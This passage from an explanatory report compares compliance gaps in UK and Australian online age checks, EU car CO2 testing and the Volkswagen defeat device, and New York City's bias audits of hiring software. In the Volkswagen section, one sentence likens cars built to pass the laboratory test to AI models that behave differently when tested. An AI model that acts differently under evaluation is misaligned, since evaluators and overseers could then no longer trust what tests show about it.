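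In the earlier cost model, F therefore includes the advertising revenue a site loses when visitors leave, and a site that ignores the law may gain business. The expected penalty is small for an obscure site. Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 pornography services, and by July 2026 it had investigated the providers of 88. It had fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million, in amounts from £50,000 to £1.35 million. Enforcement seems to work on the sites it reaches, since 73% of the 88 either added checks or blocked British users. Ofcom also prioritizes sites that are growing because they don't check ages, which makes defiance riskier for the sites that profit most from it.

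### Children who moved to other sites

If children still reach harmful material under such a law, the cause may be weak checks, children getting round sound ones, or children moving to services that ignore the law. Displacement, the last of these, needs a different remedy, because improving the checks on compliant sites would only send more people elsewhere.

The best evidence comes from software that Ofcom had installed on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14. It recorded each child's visits to sites and apps for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. Eight per cent of the children, or about 56, visited a pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks. The other half reached sites where pornography was openly available, and Ofcom thinks they most likely saw some. Sixty-five per cent of the visits lasted less than ten seconds and 87% less than thirty.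 This is consistent with children meeting an age check and leaving.

Nearly half of the 257 pornography sites that the children visited had no age check. Only five children visited pornography sites both in this round and in an earlier one held before the duty began. Their combined visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub in the first round and tried 25 sites in the second. Five children are far too few for an estimate, but their browsing records show children moving to other sites more directly than a survey could.

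Search engines make it easy to find pornography sites that don't check ages. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% had come straight from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom tested general pornography searches in May 2026, a third of the results on Google's first page led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. The Online Safety Act requires search engines to minimise children's exposure to pornography but not to check ages. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

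Displacement doesn't seem to have cancelled out the benefit, though. Total traffic fell by a third, which wouldn't have happened if everyone who left the compliant sites had gone elsewhere. Some of the missing visitors may have been using virtual private networks (VPNs), which the traffic data only partly capture. Others probably watched less. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they had cut down since the checks arrived. The traffic figures don't separate adults from children, so they can't show how much of the fall was among children, as Parliament wanted.

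### VPNs and borrowed accounts

A VPN routes a user's traffic through another computer, often abroad, so a website may treat a teenager in Leeds as a visitor from the Netherlands and not ask for proof of age. Ofcom, using estimates from the data company Similarweb, puts daily users of VPN apps in Britain at 2.2 million, up from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025. The estimates don't show users' ages, but Ofcom also surveyed 2,167 children aged 11 to 17 in March 2026. A quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months, for any reason. Only 5% had used one to reach content meant for older people or features with an age restriction.

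Britain has about five and a half million children of that age, so 5% is around 275,000. Even if all of them were new users who connected every day, they would account for little more than a quarter of the extra million. Some children won't have admitted it, but the true number would have to be almost four times as high to explain the whole increase. Most of the increase more likely came from adults who don't want to upload a passport to a pornography site. Among people who said they got around the checks, 96% mentioned at least one concern about personal data.

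The average may understate evasion among older teenagers. In a separate survey of people who had watched pornography online, 77% of the 16- and 17-year-olds had used a VPN at some point, though not necessarily to watch pornography.

Children can also get round a check by using an adult's account, borrowing a credit card or asking an older brother to show his face. Internet Matters, an online-safety charity, found that only 7% of the children who said they had bypassed a check had used a VPN. Some users have fooled facial age estimation with a video-game character. The trade association for age-check companies says that such tricks usually work only where a service has switched off or weakened its safeguards. Its members sell the checks, so it has a reason to blame how services set them up, but it may still be right.

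In another Ofcom survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round a highly effective age check, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. On these figures, evasion looks like a smaller problem than displacement for pornography. But the evidence on evasion is the weakest, because it relies on teenagers admitting it to researchers and nobody has a good count of borrowed accounts.

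### Weak checks on dating apps and social media

On dating apps, the checks themselves seem to have been the problem. According to the research company Ipsos, 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three largest dating apps in May 2025, and the same share did in December, five months into the new regime. The December sample had only 118 teenagers, so a fall of a few points could have gone unnoticed. But the visitors averaged between one and four hours on each app that month, which suggests that at least some had got past the age check. The four dating services that Ofcom examined relied mainly on facial estimation. Most hadn't set a challenge age, and two had no liveness detection. The services have since begun to fix both problems.

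Social media services have more freedom, because they are open to children and only need to keep them away from certain material. Five of the nine that Ofcom examined ask for proof of age when a user tries to open adult content, so only 2–5% of their users completed a check in any month. The other four still start by asking all users to declare their age, then run software that infers it from their behaviour on the service. They may demand stronger proof if this leaves the user's age in doubt.

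The companies argue, reasonably, that age inference is less intrusive than collecting identity documents from millions of teenagers. Ofcom objects that the software needs data on how a child uses the service before it can estimate their age, and the child may see harmful posts in the meantime. Ofcom also says there is little evidence that inference works. It asked the four services how many users they treated as children and compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each one. Some services' numbers were consistently lower, so they may have missed a large share of their child users. Part of the gap could arise because Ofcom's estimates include people who browse without logging in, while the services mostly counted accounts. Ofcom withheld the names and numbers, so outsiders can't judge how large the gap is. Ofcom wants these services to replace or supplement inference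 unless they can prove that it is highly effective.

Better checks wouldn't necessarily change what children see. Ofcom's surveys found that children most often encountered harmful content through the service's own recommendations. A network that has correctly identified a girl as 13 can still recommend a video about extreme dieting if its moderators haven't recognised it as harmful. In one encouraging result, the share of 11- to 17-year-olds who had seen something online that they considered inappropriate and that upset or scared them fell from 29% to 24%. Ofcom doesn't attribute either this fall or the flat 70–73% figure to age checks.

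### Australia: five million accounts

Australia chose a simpler rule. Since 10 December 2025, major social media platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age*. Companies face fines of up to A$109.2 million.

*Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, published by the country's online-safety regulator, eSafety, gives the total for the first half of December. By March the platforms had removed over 310,000 more, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*. Australia has about two million people aged 10 to 15, so the platforms had removed more than two accounts for each of them.

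eSafety also surveyed children and parents, as part of a two-year study of more than 4,000 of them, and the change was much smaller:

| Australians under 16 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

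The account totals and the survey can both be right. One child may have had accounts on several platforms, some of them long abandoned, and a child who lost an account could open another. Many children also watch videos without logging in or borrow a relative's profile, which the law doesn't forbid. The number of deleted accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media. The fall in the share who felt left out is more promising, since one argument for a national age limit is that no child wants to be the only one in class without an account.

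Most of the children who had accounts before the law still had one three months later, mainly because platforms checked ages poorly. Of those with accounts, 50.2% said a platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age and 18.2% said a check had estimated it wrongly, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

On 31 March eSafety named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube as its main concerns. AdNews' *Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube named over age law compliance* (2026) reports that some platforms had prompted children to try an age check even after they declared that they were under 16. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* adds that some let children repeat the same check until they passed. With the hypothetical program described earlier, a 15-year-old has a 37% chance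 of passing as 16. If the errors were independent, three attempts would raise that to 75%. The real gain would be smaller because errors about the same face aren't fully independent, though changing the lighting between attempts could make them less correlated.

A platform that offers unlimited attempts can truthfully report that it checks ages. That would formally comply with a law that only required a check, but "reasonable steps" is a broader test. eSafety has to show which steps were open to the platform, how well they would have worked, what they would have cost and which ones the platform took. A child having an account doesn't prove a breach. This standard is harder to exploit than a fixed list, but slower to enforce. In March eSafety aimed to decide on enforcement by mid-2026, but by late October it hadn't taken any of the five platforms to court. Ofcom issued fines faster, partly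 because a pornography site with no age check is an easy case.

Lawsuits now look likely. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anika Wells, the communications minister, said in October that the eSafety commissioner was preparing her case. The commissioner can now demand internal documents and question current and former employees, according to *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (InternetUA, 2026). Those powers could matter a great deal, because so much of the American case against Meta rested on internal messages.

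Displacement is less evident in Australia than in British pornography. In January eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) noted that downloads of alternative apps had jumped without a matching rise in use. A teenager gains little from a new social network if her friends aren't on it, whereas a pornography user can easily switch to a similar site. So many under-16s also kept their accounts that few had a reason to leave. Displacement could grow if the checks improve.

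### What would settle the argument

Regulators and children's charities mostly think the age checks are a good start but need tougher enforcement. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* says that "the job is not done". The UK Safer Internet Centre told Ofcom that harmful content persists on platforms with weak age checks and minimal moderation. On this view, the results are disappointing because some companies haven't really complied, and the dating apps and the unchallenged Australian teenagers are good evidence of that.

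Critics doubt that the benefits of stricter checks would outweigh the harms. Adults lose privacy and children lose access to legitimate discussion, while the regulators' most impressive figures are counts of checks and deleted accounts, which don't measure harm avoided. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents may have been exposed through a contractor that handled age appeals. Citing American research, a British and Irish association for technology law warned Ofcom that age checks had strengthened the market position of sites that break the law.

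In Australia, the free-speech objection has reached the highest court. Reddit and a group called the Digital Freedom Project argued in early November that the law burdens the freedom of political communication that the courts find implied in the constitution. The government called the age limit a modest measure to minimise harm (The Express Tribune, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*, 2026) and said it was necessary to protect developing brains (Newsday, *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed*, 2026).

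The critics are right that a count of checks proves very little, but it doesn't follow that the checks do nothing. More of the same data won't resolve the disagreement. Four other kinds would help:

- **Tests with real children.** If regulators had teenagers of known age try each service, with their parents' consent, and published how many got in, weak checks would be easy to distinguish from clever evasion.
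- **Exposure by assigned age.** Services could report what harmful content reaches children whom they have correctly identified, and researchers could compare it with what reaches children who pass as adults. If the two groups see about the same amount, the problem is moderation and recommendations, and stricter age checks won't solve it.
- **The same children over time.** Ofcom's device study would be far more informative with several hundred children who visited pornography sites before and after a change, instead of five. It could show whether they watch less or just watch elsewhere.
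- **Outcomes on either side of the age limit.** Australians just under 16 are very similar to those just over it, except that the law covers only the younger group. If the limit improves sleep or mental health, a gap should appear between them. It would be small at first, because most of the older group also spent part of their childhood under the law and many of the younger group still have accounts.

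Any assessment of the age checks should also count the harms they cause, including data breaches and adults wrongly shut out. eSafety plans to publish results from its study until 2028 and considers it too early to judge whether the law has achieved its aims. One early finding is that parents' awareness of their children's social media use has declined in some groups, particularly for girls and 10- to 12-year-olds, perhaps because children now have a reason to hide it.

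Britain intends to follow Australia before those results are in. In June 2026 the government announced that it would bar under-16s from certain social media services, probably from spring 2027. Some accepted methods won't help much with checking whether someone is 16, because even a 17-year-old can't hold a credit card and may not have a passport. That leaves services more dependent on facial estimation, so it matters more how they treat the many users who look about 16.

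## Car emissions: cars built to pass the laboratory test

A laboratory can measure the carbon dioxide (CO2) from a car's exhaust more precisely than a website can estimate a stranger's age, but carmakers still found ways to satisfy the test without serving its purpose. By 2017, new European cars emitted about 39% more CO2 on the road than in the official test, and most of the growth in that gap seems to have come from lawful preparation for the test.

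### One figure with three uses

Every new model needs type approval before a manufacturer can sell it in the European Union. For the emissions test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. Until 2017 the schedule was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which lasted 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres and averaged about 34 km/h. The official fuel consumption is also calculated from the exhaust, because nearly all the carbon in the fuel becomes CO2. A fixed schedule makes cars comparable, but it also means that engineers know years in advance how the car will be driven in the test.

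Dealers show the resulting figures to buyers, and many governments base car taxes on the CO2 figure. Since 2009 the EU has also set mandatory targets for the average CO2 figure of each manufacturer's new cars. The target for 2015 was 130 grams per kilometre (g/km).

Since 2019 the penalty for missing a target has been €95 for each g/km of excess, multiplied by the number of cars the manufacturer registered that year. A manufacturer that registered a million cars and was 3 g/km over would owe €285 million. If it could close the gap with better engines for €200 million or better test preparation for €20 million, preparation would be the obvious choice. Preparation would also make the cars look more economical in the showroom and lower the buyers' tax, regardless of what the cars emit on the road.

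Buyers have little reason to complain about the tax saving, although they spend more on fuel than they expected. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz et al., 2019) puts this unexpected fuel cost at about €400 a year for a typical new car and cites an estimate that 11 European countries lost about €10 billion in tax revenue in 2016. A manufacturer that reported realistic figures had to spend more than its rivals to reach the same target.

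A company in California often had to change its product to avoid printing a cancer warning, but a European carmaker worried about a high CO2 figure could lower the figure without changing the car much.

### Lawful ways to lower the figure

Regulators last amended the NEDC in the 1990s, well before the mandatory targets, and its rules left manufacturers a lot of freedom:

- **Road load.** The manufacturer lets a car coast on a track and measures how quickly it slows down. The laboratory uses the result to set the resistance of the rollers. A light car with low-resistance tyres on a smooth track slows less, so the engine later has less work to do.
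- **Vehicle preparation.** A fully charged battery, for example, reduces the electricity that the engine has to generate during the test.
- **Test settings and tolerances.** The laboratory can choose a favourable temperature within the permitted range, and the driver can stay at the economical edge of the permitted speeds. The air conditioning is off.
- **The declared value.** Manufacturers could declare a figure slightly below the measured one. The difference was typically around 4%, according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, from a British vehicle-rental trade association.

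Small reductions in the test result compound. If five adjustments each cut the result by 3%, the official figure falls to 0.97⁵, or 86%, of what it would have been. A car that actually emits 100 g/km then has an official figure of 86 g/km, and its real emissions are 16% higher than that figure.

Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributes more than a third of the gap to road-load values and another that attributes more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory. These categories may overlap, so the two shares can't safely be added together. New technology explains a smaller part of the gap. Stop-start systems, for instance, save more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving.

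### The gap from 2001 to 2017

The longest record of the gap comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. It defines the gap as

(on-road CO2 − official CO2) / official CO2.

The ICCT's 2019 report used data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including company fuel cards, magazine road tests and websites where drivers record their fuel use. One of the main sources was the German website Spritmonitor. The researchers divided the total fuel each car used by the total distance it travelled and compared the result with the official figure for that model.

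Applied to the EU average, the Spritmonitor data give this series:

| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated on-road CO2 (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

The 39% figure for 2017 is slightly higher because it gives equal weight to private cars (36%) and company cars (42%). Company car drivers drive more on motorways and have less reason to save fuel.

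Any difference between how people who log every tank of petrol drive and how everyone else drives could explain the trend only if it had grown every year. A German survey designed to be representative also gave similar results. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which points to engineers preparing the new car for the test rather than drivers suddenly changing their habits.

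The targets still seem to have reduced on-road emissions somewhat. These fell by only 2 g/km between 2001 and 2007, then by 17 g/km over the next ten years. Fuel prices and the recession may have contributed, but the faster decline fits the timing of the targets. Official emissions fell by 40 g/km over the same ten years, so the on-road reduction was less than half the official one.

After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Manufacturers had met the 2015 target two years early and did not face the next one until 2020. They may also have used up most of the flexibilities, or become more cautious after the Volkswagen scandal.

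### Volkswagen and the line into fraud

The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, not CO2. Controlling NOx in a diesel engine uses extra fuel, causes wear or consumes a chemical additive. Volkswagen installed software that detected the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the NOx controls fully in the laboratory and reduced them on the road.

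A standard laboratory test could not expose cars built to pass it. Evaluators now face a similar problem with AI models that behave differently when tested. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly met the limit, so meeting it was technically possible.

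In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling cars whose emissions were up to 40 times the limit. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used to pass the laboratory test, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

The rules allow carmakers to charge the battery before a test. Volkswagen, by contrast, hid prohibited software and told regulators that its cars complied. The concealment and the false statement make this fraud, whereas most of the CO2 gap came from practices that followed the letter of the rules.

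Some designs were harder to classify as legal or illegal, because EU law lets software reduce emission controls when this is necessary to protect the engine. Several manufacturers reduced theirs outside a temperature range that included the laboratory's, and argued that this was lawful. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against one such design, whose emission controls worked fully only between 15 and 33°C.

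### A new cycle, road tests and fuel meters

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster and has stricter rules on preparation. A year later it covered all new cars. For NOx, the EU added an on-road test with portable instruments, mandatory for most new cars after September 2019. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road and still pass. The official CO2 figure still comes from the laboratory.

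The gap was much smaller under the new cycle. Again using Spritmonitor data, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, calculated that cars registered in 2018 had a gap of 30% against the old test and about 8% against the new one. The gap then began to grow. ICCT (2024) put it at 14.1% for 2022, though Díaz and her co-authors, using revised calculations, put it at 11–12% for 2021 to 2023.

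When the 14% estimate came out, the carmakers' association ACEA objected that the data were not fully representative, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. Better data now come from meters that new cars with engines have had to carry since 2021, which record each car's lifetime fuel use and distance. Workshops read the meters during repairs, and some cars transmit the data to the manufacturer. ACEA was right that the website's users were not typical, but the meters show a larger gap than the website did, probably because the meter data include company cars.

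Díaz and colleagues analysed meter readings from nearly 8 million cars:

| Year of registration | Gap for ordinary cars, including hybrids without a plug | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The 2023 figures are the least certain because the sample covers only 13% of ordinary cars and 16% of plug-in hybrids registered that year. Early samples can mislead, as they did for 2021. The Commission's first report on the meters found that petrol cars registered that year emitted 23.7% more than their official figure and diesel cars 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. A later sample with about four times as many cars from 2021 put the petrol gap at about 18%.

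The average gap for ordinary cars was about 9% at Toyota but 26% at Renault and Fiat. Some of the difference may come from how their customers drive, but it suggests that laboratory testing does not inevitably produce a gap of nearly a fifth.

Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions for all new cars fell by 28%, from 147 to 106 g/km, while estimated on-road emissions fell by 15%. Without zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the on-road figure by 1%. The on-road estimates probably understate the fall, because they use Spritmonitor for the earlier years and the meters for the later ones, and the meters give higher readings. If the 2018 on-road figure is about 5% too low, the true on-road falls were nearer 19% for all new cars and 6% without zero-emission cars.

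Most of the real improvement in emissions came from electric cars. They produce no exhaust in the laboratory or on the road, so a manufacturer that meets its target by selling more of them also serves the target's purpose.

### Raising the figure to ease the next target

The change of test briefly gave manufacturers a reason to make their cars' emissions look worse. In 2017 the Commission proposed that each manufacturer's emissions in 2025 should be 15% below their 2021 level, as measured by the new test, the WLTP. The 2021 target still depended on the old test, the NEDC. A low NEDC figure therefore helped a manufacturer meet the 2021 target, and a high WLTP figure made the 2025 target easier to meet. *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, called this a "huge incentive" that the Commission had created unintentionally.

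In 2018 the Commission's scientists examined 114 sets of test data and found that manufacturers declared WLTP values 4.5% higher, on average, than the measured ones. Under the old test they had usually declared values below the measured ones. The scientists also found some evidence that manufacturers had configured test cars to emit more. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) reported that a paper it obtained from the Commission described altered gear-shift patterns and depleted batteries. Under the old test, manufacturers had started with charged batteries to lower emissions.

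T&E's *Documents reveal* works through the effect on a car that properly emits 100 g/km:

1. Test preparation adds 5%, so the laboratory measures 105 g/km.
2. The manufacturer declares 4.5% more than that, or about 110 g/km.
3. A 15% cut from 110 gives a target of 93.5 g/km, instead of 85.

The manufacturer would then need a real cut of only 6.5%.

Carmakers may also have declared higher values as a precaution, because they had little experience with the WLTP and risked failing later production checks if they declared too low a figure. Caution doesn't explain testing a car with a depleted battery, but 114 early data sets aren't enough to establish how common such tricks were. The final regulation, adopted in 2019, calculated the starting point from measured values instead of declared ones. Manufacturers could therefore no longer raise the starting point by declaring more than they measured,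 though they could still raise the measured value by preparing the car to emit more.

### The plug-in hybrid's assumed driver

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the mains or on an engine. Its official CO2 figure therefore depends on how often the owner is supposed to charge it. Regulators use a "utility factor", U, the share of distance that they assume the car travels mainly on battery power:

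official CO2 = U × E + (1 − U) × C

Here E is the car's emissions while it draws on the battery, and C is its emissions once the battery is low. If E is zero, C is 150 g/km and the utility factor is 80%, the official figure is 30 g/km. If the owner actually drives 30% of the distance on electricity, the car emits 105 g/km, three and a half times as much.

Drivers charge their plug-in hybrids much less than the formula assumed. Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles*, which draws on data from about a million cars, reports that they use an average of 5.9 litres per 100 kilometres, compared with about 7 for ordinary cars.

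The utility factor, the share of driving assumed to be electric, rises with a plug-in hybrid's electric range, so a manufacturer can lower the official emissions figure by fitting a bigger battery, whether or not anyone charges it. In T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the official average fell from 28 g/km for cars registered in 2023 to 24 g/km for 2024, while the on-road average rose from 138 to 145 g/km, only 14% below that of conventional cars. T&E campaigns against plug-in hybrids, but the readings come from EU data on 220,000 cars.

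The EU planned to correct the utility factor in two steps. The first applied to new models from 2025 and to existing models from 2026, and the second was due to begin on 29 November 2026. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, judged the first correction still too optimistic and the second about right.

In March 2026, carmakers and suppliers asked the European Commission's president to freeze the utility factor for plug-in hybrids. In their letter, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), they called for a "technology-neutral approach" and stressed their investments. InfluenceMap's *European Automotive Industry Seeks to Carve Out a Long-Term Role* quotes minutes of a meeting where the suppliers' association complained that the factor penalised plug-in hybrids.

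On 28 November, one day before the change was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to give manufacturers time to improve these cars and an incentive to extend their range. From 2030, it would regularly update the factor using real driving data. EU governments and the European Parliament can still object.

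Manufacturers knew that the correction was coming, and they can meet the target in other ways that don't depend on customers' behaviour, although the industry is right that a carmaker can't make its customers plug in and that a late change to the formula can upset plans for models already in development. The case for rewarding range is also weak so far. T&E found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 5% more on the road than those from 2021, although their average electric range had grown by 25%. Cars with more than 80 kilometres of range may do better, since a driver can cover most daily trips on one charge, but the average figures don't show this.

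### From measuring real use to counting it

The new test cycle greatly reduced the gap between official and on-road emissions for ordinary cars, while plug-in hybrids came to account for a much larger share of the excess. Suppose that of 100 new cars, 70 have ordinary engines, 10 are plug-in hybrids and 20 are electric. An ordinary car that emits 169 g/km on the road exceeds its official figure by 19%, or about 27 g/km. For a plug-in hybrid at T&E's 2024 averages, the difference is 121 g/km. The 10 plug-in hybrids would then account for about 39% of the emissions missing from the official figures.

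The fuel meters revealed this shift but have not stopped it, because the targets still use the laboratory figure. The plug-in formula may also matter for longer than the EU once planned, because a weaker 2035 target would leave room for some cars with engines. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee voted to lower that target from a 100% cut in emissions to 87.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026).

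The Commission has until the end of 2026 to assess whether it could use the meters to adjust each manufacturer's result from 2030 onward. If it does, manufacturers would have a reason to influence which cars report their data, particularly while owners can refuse to let an inspector read the meter. Wireless reporting, which the EU is phasing in with its next emissions standard, should make that harder. Manufacturers would also have a reason to sell plug-in hybrids to people who can charge at home, and to stop selling them to company fleets that pay for petrol but not for electricity.

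## New York City's bias audits of hiring software: a law that leaves the employer to decide whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a bias audit of their hiring software only if they rely on it heavily enough. Employers judge this themselves, and usually nobody outside the company can tell whether they do. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits of 391 employers in late 2023. The study found audits for 18 of the employers.

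### What employers have to do

The city enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. No other government had required bias audits of commercial software before. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that score CVs or rank candidates for promotion. An employer that uses one must:

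- have an independent auditor test it for bias every year;
- publish a summary of the latest audit on its website;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least 10 business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool assesses.

The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Most employers rent these tools, but the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere, so the duties fall on the employer alone.

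The law aims to reduce discrimination in hiring and uses a published audit as the proxy. Wright and colleagues describe how publishing audits should reduce discrimination. Candidates who read an audit can avoid employers with biased software, and employers who fear losing candidates or facing a lawsuit will demand fairer software. But candidates have few options besides not applying. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as one for a disability, but the employer doesn't have to offer everyone a human review.

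### When software counts

The law applies to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, DCWP's rules limit this to three situations:

- The employer relies on the software's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached by other means, including human judgement.

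Suppose a bank and an insurer rent the same program, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. The bank weights the score at 40%, and the CV and a work sample at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The insurer weights all three equally, so it needs no audit as long as it doesn't use the score to overrule its recruiters. But the score may still decide who gets an interview at the insurer. If its recruiters give nearly everyone between 70 and 80 for the CV and the work sample, while the program's scores run from 5 to 95, the program's scores determine most of the ranking.

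Without written weights, it is even less clear whether the law applies. A recruiter who sees a low score at the top of a CV may read the rest less generously, and her employer can still sincerely say that she made the decision.

An employer isn't exempt just because a human makes the final decision, since the law covers screening at any stage. But employers don't need an audit for software they use to search a bank of CVs or choose whom to invite to apply, according to DCWP's guide to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

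Companies often decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. In most of the earlier cases, an inspector could check the answer, for example by reading a bakery's recipe. Here the answer depends on what happens inside a hiring department, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion. From outside, an employer that lowers the score's weight only on paper to avoid an audit looks the same as one that really makes its recruiters read more applications. The first complies only in form, much like the British companies that held exactly half of a subsidiary's shares, while the second may be doing what legislators wanted.

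### The impact ratio

The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bases it on selection rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the software moves to the next stage. In an invented case with 1,000 applicants:

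| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Hispanic | 150 | 39 | 26% | 0.87 |
| Black | 250 | 55 | 22% | 0.73 |

American employers tend to compare such figures with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment law that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. The 0.73 for Black applicants falls below that threshold, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because the software might be measuring a skill the job needs. Nor does a ratio above 0.8 prove that a tool is fair. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the four-fifths rule and sets no minimum ratio.

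For tools that only produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a problem because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-curve scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of all applicants, it interviews about 6% of the higher-scoring group and 4% of the other, a ratio of about 0.66.

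### What the ratio leaves out

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors are not allowed to guess it from names or infer it with software. The published summary must include the number of people in the unknown category, but the ratios leave them out. If 600 of 1,000 applicants leave the question blank, the ratios cover only the other 400.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense because a ratio based on five people means very little. But the audits that Wright and colleagues examined omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. If the software causes a small group to get few interviews, every audit could miss it.

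An employer can rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling can hide a bad result at one employer. Suppose one employer's software selects 200 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5. The vendor's other customers together select 1,800 of 4,500 men and 1,710 of 4,500 women, a ratio of 0.95. The pooled ratio is 0.91, and the first employer can publish that figure. The customers don't have to use the tool for the same kind of job. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements except that the summary must explain where the data came from.

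Bias audits under Local Law 144 don't cover age or disability. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reached the first American settlement over biased hiring software, in a case about a system that automatically rejected older applicants.

The law also doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool predicts job performance. With enough applicants, a program that picked them at random would have impact ratios close to 1, but it would be useless to the employer and to qualified candidates.

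An employer can keep using a tool even if the audit result is bad. DCWP states that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit, though federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. Because of those laws, an employer might prefer not to publish a bad result.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues drew most of their sample from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites, as a determined applicant might, but didn't apply for any jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

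| | Employers | Audits | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Students who failed to find an audit had often clicked through about 19 pages. Some employers put the documents in a website footer or among privacy notices and diversity statements. One published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software.

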